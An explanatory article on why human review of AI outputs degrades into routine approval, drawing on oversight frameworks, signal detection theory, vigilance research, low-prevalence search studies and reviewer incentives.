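# Human review of AI outputs: why it turns into routine approval, and what keeps it meaningful

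## What is a human reviewer supposed to do, and how can we tell whether it works?

Human review of AI outputs, which laws and policy papers usually call human oversight, means that a person checks what an AI system has produced (a diagnosis, a credit score, a piece of code) and, if it is wrong, corrects or stops it before it has consequences. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and software companies use human review, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk.

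In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check a language model's grading of two exercises, with 41 student answers each. The participants had a printed sample solution, the answers with the model's points beside them, and 20 minutes, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that the university's examination rules required a human check. Many participants tried to go through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

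### Approving outputs and watching systems

A *human in the loop* must approve the system's output before it takes effect, as when the university releases no mark until a lecturer has signed it off. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can step in. For example, the system might publish its marks straight away while the lecturer follows them on a screen and can suspend the grading if something looks wrong.

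In-the-loop and on-the-loop review differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a lecturer in the loop does nothing, the marks are held up and students complain, so she is under pressure to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A lecturer on the loop who does nothing lets every mark through. Nobody complains, and the log of a week in which she didn't intervene looks the same whether or not she watched the screen.

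A *reviewer* judges outputs one by one, like the graders with their 82 answers. A *supervisor* watches a running system and intervenes when needed, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. Reviewers mostly work in the loop and supervisors on it. But an auditor who checks a sample of last month's welfare decisions is also a reviewer, even though those decisions have already taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the harm may already have happened by then.

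One person can also both review individual outputs and help oversee the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the tool's reading of a patient's scan and may also report a recurring fault to the people responsible for the tool. A clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's performance across many patients, which no single scan would reveal.

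Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their minimum standard is that a person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors in a system that gives no sign of failing is harder. The most demanding standard is that the person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to leave correct outputs unchanged as well as catch errors. A radiologist who overrules the tool on every doubtful scan will catch its errors but also introduce many of her own.

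### What a working check needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most widely used account of what effective oversight requires in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power (she can change what the system does or its consequences), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The EDPS based its recommendations on these conditions, and Gaube and colleagues turned them into questions about actual workplaces. For a reviewer at a desk, the conditions amount to having information, competence, time, authority and motivation.

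The graders had the answer, the points and the sample solution for each case, but they lacked information about the model. When Faas and colleagues asked what would have helped, the graders said they wanted to know what the AI was good at and how it had reached its marks. Displaying information is also not enough. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the relevant cue is available, whether the person notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. A reviewer may miss a warning buried among fifty others, or notice a probability score of 70% but take it for a certainty.

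A competent reviewer knows the subject and also how the system tends to fail. A good radiologist may not know which kinds of scan the software often gets wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore advises that training should include cases in which the system made a mistake.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. Fifteen seconds may be enough to check a one-line answer in a programming test, but not a page of reasoning. Even reviewers who have enough time may be unable to use it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. They count this as a loss of self-control, although the fault lies in the job and not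 the person.

A reviewer can have formal authority to refuse an output but be unable to use it in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that routinely ignores the reviewer's objections. The EDPS describes a milder and probably more common version. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared questions from their superiors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a sensible test, which is that an override should not harm the reviewer's career, even where her employer measures output per hour.

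That leaves motivation, which Faas and colleagues say depends largely on how the employer arranges the work. A lecturer who used to grade exams, for example, now has to look for faults in a machine's grading, which can be monotonous and make little use of the expertise that qualified them for the job. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make the problem worse, as Gaube and colleagues note.

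These lists are more useful for explaining why a check failed than for showing that one works. The "if and only if" in Sterz and colleagues' account is true partly by definition, because they define sufficient knowledge as knowing enough to achieve the oversight's purpose. Their conditions do not specify how much time per case or how much training is enough. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped identify unclear responsibilities (in the hiring case, two overseers could each have left the matter to the other), but the exercise did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

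### Rubber-stamping, complacency and automation bias

People often use these three terms interchangeably. They describe different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

*Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection. The term applies whatever the reviewer's reason, so a grader who signs the whole pile unread is rubber-stamping whether she is tired, short of time, indifferent or told not to change anything. A grader who reads every answer carefully is also rubber-stamping if nobody would act on a rejection, because her reading could not have changed the outcome.

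*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. For example, after thirty correct marks in a row, the grader starts checking only every fifth answer. Checking few outputs is reasonable, not complacent, if the system errs once in a million cases and its errors do little harm.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's output instead of examining the evidence for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can be an omission, where the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission, where she acts on the system's wrong advice. It can happen even while she is looking at the evidence. For example, the grader sees that the model gave four points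 out of five, reads the student's answer, and finds in it what a four-point answer ought to contain.

Complacency concerns how much a person checks, and automation bias concerns how the machine's answer affects her judgement. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Telling them apart requires a written record of the person's own answer from before she saw the machine's, and most workplaces do not ask for one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure that uses such records to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly, then gave up that judgement after seeing a wrong output from the system.

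### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One reviewer examines them, catches 8 of the errors and also rejects 20 correct outputs, so she rejects 28 and approves 972. A colleague opens none of the files and rejects 28 at random, so he also approves 972. On average he catches 2.8% of the 10 errors, or 0.28 of an error per batch, and in about three batches out of four he catches none.

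| | Examines the outputs | Rejects 28 at random (averages) | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 10 | 8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 990 | 20 | 27.72 | 0 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 97.8% | 96.3% | 99.0% |

An employer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the first two reviewers apart. Scoring reviewers by the share of their decisions that are right (the bottom row) is even worse. The person who approves everything scores highest, because errors are rare.

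Better measures come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for people who check AI, with the system's error as the signal. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. It is 80% for the reviewer who examines the files and 2.8% for the one who does not. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, which is 2.0% and 2.8% respectively.

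Two further quantities lie behind these rates. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, whatever her readiness to reject. The *criterion*, written c, is how strong the evidence of error must be before she rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, explains sensitivity as the distance between flawed and sound work in the checker's eyes, and the criterion as the place where the checker draws the line. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are

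d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The examining reviewer has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.6. Her colleague's hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, so his d′ is zero, and no amount of extra strictness would help him. If he rejected half of all outputs he would catch half the errors, and half the correct outputs would go with them.

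She can choose to be more suspicious. Suppose she lowers her criterion to zero while her ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same. If the evidence follows the bell curves that the theory assumes, she will catch about 9 of the 10 errors and reject about 73 correct outputs instead of 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

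Overall accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a word puzzle. Those who saw an AI recommendation were about as accurate overall as those who worked alone, but they accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The researchers could detect this difference only because each puzzle had a known answer.

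### Why a test needs known answers

The EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. The figure alone cannot settle those questions, because officers who studied every file would also nearly always agree with a good system. A high *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, does not prove diligence either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a close look at individual cases. Review time can show that someone did not examine a file, for example if they approved forty pages in three seconds, but it cannot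 show that they did, because a file may be open for ten minutes without being read.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that an auditor using a regulatory checklist can easily check whether a stop button exists and whether staff have been trained, without learning whether anyone catches errors. The alternative is to have people oversee a system for a set period and count the wrong outputs they detect and correctly override. This test costs far more, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

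Such a count is possible only where someone knows which outputs were wrong. An organisation can mix known faults, called *planted errors*, into the ordinary outputs, or have experts recheck a sample of the approved ones. It can also wait for errors to surface. For AI-generated research and software, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes logging each defect and whether it was found during review, after review or only once the product was in use. This takes little effort, but it overstates the share of errors that reviewers catch, because errors that nobody finds are not counted. If one of the two errors that the examining reviewer missed never surfaces, her record will show 8 out of 9 instead of 8 out of 10. Re-examining only the outputs that reviewers reject would quickly expose the random reviewer, since about 1 in 100 of his rejections is justified, compared with 8 in 28 of hers,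 but it would miss any errors among the 972 approvals.

The number of known errors also matters. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the usual 95% interval for the true hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Where real errors are rare, collecting enough of them would take a long time, which is a good practical reason to plant some.

Some outputs have no agreed right answer to test a reviewer against. Two lecturers may disagree about whether an essay deserves three points or four. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the harder case of fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to apply the software provider's idea of fairness or may use another. Without a settled answer, nobody can show that the machine's output led the reviewer to a wrong decision. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that one must choose a standard of fairness before measuring anyone's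 ability to detect unfairness, so the resulting hit rate applies only to that standard. A result also shows only how the reviewer performed at the time of the test. Someone who catches eight errors in ten when fresh in the morning may do much worse by the afternoon, and Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often an organisation should repeat such a test.

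## How long can people watch for rare faults before attention fades?

A reviewer can catch a smaller share of faults as a shift goes on, even if the outputs and her instructions stay the same. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the *vigilance decrement*. Research on it began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the work of tank crews, points out that these operators had long training and every reason to concentrate. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why they missed the submarines.

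### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test, published in 1948, replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. A 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface one step per second, occasionally skipping a step, and participants had to report each skip. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the frequency as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. Roughly one movement in every 100 to 150 was therefore a skip.

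In the two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. Later experiments showed a similar pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection started near 85% and ended near 75%. In the other two, it started at about 67% and 72% and ended slightly above 50%.

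Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, he found a small loss in detection that was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He complained that many researchers averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the fall. In a later review, he estimated that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

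These figures describe groups. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of theories and evidence, notes that individuals rarely follow the smooth group curve. Someone planning shifts can therefore reasonably treat half an hour as a warning, but it does not predict when a particular person will start to miss things.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, and found that a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another group, waiting for a telephone call during a two-hour watch lowered detection overall, but detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. The call both interrupted the watch and encouraged more effort, so this result alone cannot show which helped. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive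 had no effect.

### Do people see less, or report less?

A watcher who misses more faults may have become less able to tell faults from normal items (lower sensitivity, or d′), or she may need stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). If only the criterion has changed, her false alarms fall along with her hits. Asking her to be more suspicious can loosen her criterion, but it won't restore lost sensitivity.

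In 1979 Raja Parasuraman tested four groups of listeners over three 15-minute blocks. Two groups heard bursts of noise and had to detect the ones that contained a tone, so each burst held all the information they needed. The other two heard a series of tones and had to detect the slightly louder ones, which meant comparing each tone with a standard held in memory. In each pair, one group heard 15 sounds a minute and the other heard 30. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, a sign that listeners had become less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only in the group that compared tones from memory at the faster rate. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only when participants had to compare from memory.

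In a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) found that sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority of conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss. The fall between the first and last periods, divided by a measure of the scatter in the results, averaged 0.73, with a median of 0.55. The speed of events still mattered for some tasks. When people compared physical features such as brightness from memory, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

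Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of these losses could be an artefact of easy tasks with almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher sees 20 wrong and 200 correct items in each half-hour. She catches 16 of the wrong ones in the first half-hour and 13 in the last, and never rejects a correct one. d′ can't be calculated with a false alarm rate of zero, so a researcher might count zero as half a false alarm, or 0.25%. Her d′ then appears to fall from 3.65 to 3.19. But her true false alarm rate may have fallen from 0.1% to 0.02%, a change too small to detect with 200 items. If so, her real d′ stayed at about 3.9 and she only became more reluctant to reject items.

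To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. One group's stream also included the names of other creatures as lures, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall. Other researchers objected to the team's reasoning and methods. *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence, but accepts that the artefact is real.

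McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared early and late performance across signals of different strengths. Later in the task, they found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, when a person does not respond at all. But according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies using the same method found solid evidence only for the changes in criterion and lapses. A real loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some fast and demanding tasks, but it is less certain than the 1995 effect sizes suggest.

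One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants often began by reporting more signals than there were, then cut back until their reports roughly matched the true number. The usual training would encourage this because, as Teichner observed, experimenters generally gave people a short practice in which signals were far more frequent than in the watch itself. Some of the decrement may therefore be an early form of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

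### Exhaustion, boredom or a wandering mind

Learning that faults are rare does not explain why people's attention lapses or why a break helps. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which differ on how rest, difficulty and reward should affect attention.

| Explanation | Rest | A more demanding task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching uses up limited mental resources | Helps if it is long enough to restore them | Makes the decline steeper | Helps little once resources are low |
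| Monotony leads to boredom and mindless responding | Helps by breaking the monotony, as would a change of activity | Makes the decline smaller if the task becomes more engaging | Helps while it keeps the person interested |
| Control over attention weakens and thoughts drift elsewhere | Helps if the person returns with her mind on the task | Helps if it leaves less room for other thoughts, but may also strain control | Helps if it makes concentrating seem worthwhile |

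The evidence on task difficulty supports both exhaustion and boredom as explanations for the decline in attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites several experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline, and others in which more engaging or varied tasks improved performance. These results conflict partly because tasks can be difficult in different ways. Fainter targets tend to worsen the decline, whereas more varied targets have improved performance. Luna and colleagues (2022) found a marked decline under both low and high mental load but none in between, although a later experiment did not reproduce this pattern.

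People also find watching harder than it looks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that participants in vigilance experiments rated their workload higher on a standard questionnaire than people usually rate mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In one experiment, fatigue ratings rose 120 percent over 40 minutes. This counts against the idea that watchers simply have too little to do, but not against the idea that they are bored. After an hour at a simulated air traffic control screen, participants felt both more bored and more strained.

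Rest helps, which is consistent with all three explanations. Jenkins (1958) interrupted a watch for 30 seconds every five minutes and greatly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems too short to restore an exhausted resource, so this result fits monotony or drifting attention better. It does not establish how long a break working reviewers need.

Rewards have improved performance, but only briefly. Neither mental exhaustion nor lost interest fully explains this, since exhausted people should not have been able to recover on demand, and people who had only lost interest should have kept performing better for as long as the reward was on offer. One proposal is that people unconsciously weigh the task against other things they could be doing. Another is that the brain holds an energy reserve that it uses only when the effort seems worthwhile. Such a reserve would explain the brief improvement,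 but direct evidence for it is limited.

The mind-wandering theory also has some support, since people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. But these reports cannot show whether mind-wandering causes the misses or whether weaker control over attention causes both. Neither of the 2025 reviews finds that one theory explains all the results, and *The vigilance decrement* suggests that several causes operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

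### What practice changes

Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, whereas a working reviewer may have done the job for years. Practice improves performance. Teichner cites two studies in which people missed considerably fewer signals as they gained practice. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that his participants made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, which indicates better sensitivity.

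Performance can still decline within a session despite practice. Parasuraman's listeners had practised before their three blocks began. Feltmate and colleagues (2020) had each participant complete four full-length runs of an attention test, and still found that participants adopted a stricter criterion with time on the task. Measured sensitivity also fell, though only from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some of that drop may be the artefact that Thomson and colleagues described. Teichner suspected, from his own experience as a participant, that repeated sessions also reduce motivation.

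Fisk and Schneider (1981) found an exception when they trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. Performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. A reviewer might reach that stage with a fault that always looks the same, such as a missing signature. She seems less likely to reach it with false statements in an AI-written summary, since each one is different and she has to think about what it means.

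### Does the decline occur in real jobs?

Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make people do artificial monitoring tasks they would not have chosen. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* responds by citing studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring, in which detection also worsened over time, but agrees that more realistic experiments would be useful.

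Johnson and McMenemy (1989) tested American soldiers on a more realistic task, simulated sentry duty. For three hours the soldiers stood in a foxhole position and watched a lifelike scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. When they saw one, they pressed a key and fired a rifle simulator. Over time they became slower to detect the targets, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. The slower detection does not show that the soldiers also missed more targets as the watch went on.

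Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguard work in which performance worsened within 5 to 15 minutes. Lifeguards' performance declined after as little as five minutes, and experience made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70, which Sharpe and colleagues take to mean that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, such as lasting differences between people. It also does not show how many more swimmers in trouble a lifeguard would miss.

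Sharpe and colleagues' evidence on radiologists concerns overnight shifts, after which the doctors read more slowly and less accurately. Lost sleep could explain much of that, so it is weak evidence for a decline within a normal working day. Sharpe and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that experienced operators can partly compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and its procedures.

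In some conditions the decline is small or absent. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no fall in detection, although participants missed many signals throughout. Complexity does not always prevent a decline, since Jerison (1963) found an unusually early and steep one with only three displays. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in place instead of vanishing after a moment, which is more relevant to office work. People also perform better when they control the pace.

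Both conditions often hold for a reviewer of AI outputs. A wrong sentence stays on the page until she has dealt with it, and she can reread it. Even the hurried graders in Faas and colleagues' exercise had only about four answers a minute and a sample solution beside them. Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity only when people had to judge at least 24 events a minute and make the comparison from memory. The clock experiments apply more directly to a supervisor who has to notice a brief event whenever it happens. A reviewer at a desk may also get worse over a long day, but the half-hour figure comes from a different kind of work.

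## Does a more reliable system make its reviewer less likely to catch errors?

As an AI system makes fewer errors, its reviewer usually catches a smaller share of those that remain. The total number she misses can still fall, because there are fewer to miss. This drop in the share caught is a different problem from the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that researchers have mostly studied the vigilance decrement with signals that vanish after a moment.

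### Misses rise when targets are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This is called the *prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. In AI review, the targets are the wrong outputs, and their prevalence is the system's error rate.

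Later experiments found similar increases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when researchers lowered the prevalence and changed nothing else. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed at least 40% of targets in some studies where prevalence was 10% or less.

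Professionals miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, and the miss rate was much lower. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, although people may also read more carefully when they know they are in a study. *Individual differences* also cites a miss rate of up to 95% for airport baggage screeners, but without a comparison at higher prevalence, we can't tell how much of that rate is due to rarity.

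Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a low prevalence of targets (1–30%) with a prevalence of around 50%. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one. This shift in criterion averaged 1.80 on a standardised scale, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

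The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data. Most experiments used a prevalence of 2–5% and few went below 1%, so they are weak evidence about a system that errs once in a thousand outputs.

The criterion also shifted more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The shift disappeared in some tasks without feedback, such as spotting road hazards or abnormal blood cells. It can also reverse. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, specialists became stricter about reporting one, while doctors from other fields became more likely to do so. A reviewer of AI outputs seldom learns immediately whether an approval was right,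 so her criterion may shift less than the laboratory average suggests. But radiologists rarely get immediate feedback either, and those in Evans and colleagues' study still missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

### When approving nearly everything is rational

A stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of her wrong decisions as low as possible. She should then reject an output if the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

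β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the system's error rate. The first factor is the odds that an output is correct before she has looked at it. At an error rate of 1% these odds are 99 to 1. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, β is 9.9.

Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the hit rate at this threshold is

H = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

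where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion, the reverse of Z. With a d′ of 2 and a β of 9.9, the expression in brackets is 1 − 1.15, or −0.15, and the hit rate is 44%. The table gives the results for three error rates, with the same d′ and the same costs.

| Error rate | β | Hit rate | Errors missed per 10,000 outputs | Correct outputs rejected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
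| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 146 of 1,000 | 1,546 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 44% | 56 of 100 | 158 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 10% | 9 of 10 | 5 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer approves 9,994 outputs out of 10,000 and misses nine in ten errors. This is the best she can do given the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms, although her record looks like rubber-stamping. To catch 85% of the errors again, she would have to reject about 1,700 correct outputs. She would catch seven or eight more errors, which would justify only about 76 false alarms.

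Her review is also hardly worth paying for. If she approved everything unread, the ten errors would be as bad as 100 false alarms. Careful review reduces that only to the equivalent of about 95 false alarms, not counting her time. At an error rate of 1%, the same review reduces it from 1,000 to about 716.

A d′ of 2 may be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. With that sensitivity and the same penalties for misses and false alarms, the optimal hit rate is about 7% at a 1% error rate and practically zero at 0.1%.

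The answer changes if a miss is catastrophic. Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. At an error rate of 0.1%, β is then about 1, and the reviewer should catch 84% of the errors. To do so, she has to reject almost 1,600 correct outputs in every 10,000, which an employer who wants work done quickly will not like. An employer who says a missed error would be a disaster but expects reviewers to approve nearly everything is making two demands that require different thresholds.

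The table also counts all errors as equally harmful. Improving a system may remove its trivial errors but leave the serious ones. If the average error is now more than about six times as harmful as before, and the reviewer doesn't know this, the nine misses at 0.1% do more harm than the 56 at 1%.

People do not follow the formula exactly. It gives rarity and harm equal weight, so a tenfold rise in the harm from a miss offsets a tenfold rise in the odds that an output is correct. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a higher reward for rare targets helped people detect them, but that prevalence had more influence when the two conflicted. Telling reviewers that a rare error is very serious will therefore probably help less than the formula implies.

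### Looking less

A reviewer may also miss an error because she never looked at the part of the output that contained it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "nothing there" more quickly when targets were rare.

False alarms help show whether a reviewer catches fewer errors because she is looking less or because she is applying a stricter criterion. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 8 of 10 errors and rejected 20 of 990 correct outputs, now catches only 4 errors. If she has started to open only every second output, she will also reject half as many correct ones, about 10, and her d′ will fall from 2.9 to 2.1. If she still reads every output but wants stronger evidence before rejecting it, she will reject about one correct output, and her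 d′ will stay at 2.9.

By this test, the results that Caruso and colleagues collected point mainly to the criterion, since sensitivity did not reliably fall. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to mind wandering. For displays that change during the search, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to the criterion rather than to people giving up too soon. The balance of causes probably depends on the material, since a reviewer can skip most of a 40-page report but little of a short answer.

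Looking less can be rational as well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In his model, checking stops being worthwhile once the system's error rate falls below

q† = κ/(c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the time that an undetected error costs later, and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. His example uses 5 minutes, 600 minutes and 10 minutes, which gives a threshold of 0.85%.

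Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the error rate and wants to minimise total time lets errors through at the same rate however good the system is. If 10% of drafts are wrong, she checks each one for about 12 minutes and catches more than 90% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, she checks each one for less than a minute and catches about 15%. Roughly 85 wrong drafts per 10,000 get through in both cases, so the better system saves her a lot of time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach other people. Misses fell in the earlier table because that calculation held d′ fixed, as if the reviewer always looked equally hard.

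The model also estimates how much time automation complacency wastes. Suppose the system's true error rate is above 8.5% and a reviewer believes the system is ten times as reliable as it is. She saves about 12 minutes of checking on each draft, but the net result is a loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If her employer times only the checking, she will appear more efficient. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, which checked less and let more errors through when he understated the error rate. The experiment included no human reviewers.

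Higher stakes lower the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, checking remains worthwhile until the system errs less than about once in 12,000 drafts. Someone also has to establish that the system is that reliable. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer must check 352 drafts and find no errors. To show that it is below one in 12,000, she would need about 36,000 error-free drafts. In high-stakes work, a reviewer who stops checking because the system "never fails" usually hasn't seen enough outputs to know whether it is reliable enough.

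### Withdrawing effort

These calculations assume that the reviewer bears the full loss from every error she misses. An employee usually doesn't, so she may stop trying well before her employer would want her to. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if her pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, the cost of keeping her motivated grows without limit as the AI improves.

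Suppose that checking an output takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches half of all errors. If the system errs 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by five percentage points, so she needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct result for checking to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, she needs $2,000. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, had already described a version of this problem. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by choosing a less reliable system or by dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures.

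The proof applies to employers who see only the final results. An employer who can tell whether the reviewer checked has other ways to motivate her. A summary of six experiments with more than 1,300 people, published by SERVSIG, a network of researchers who study services, suggests that people accepted faulty AI-generated content mainly because nobody held them accountable for checking it, not because they were overconfident in the AI.

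Complacency can also develop within one session. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch an automated system for failures while they did other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. The participants had apparently moved their attention to the other tasks once the system seemed predictable.

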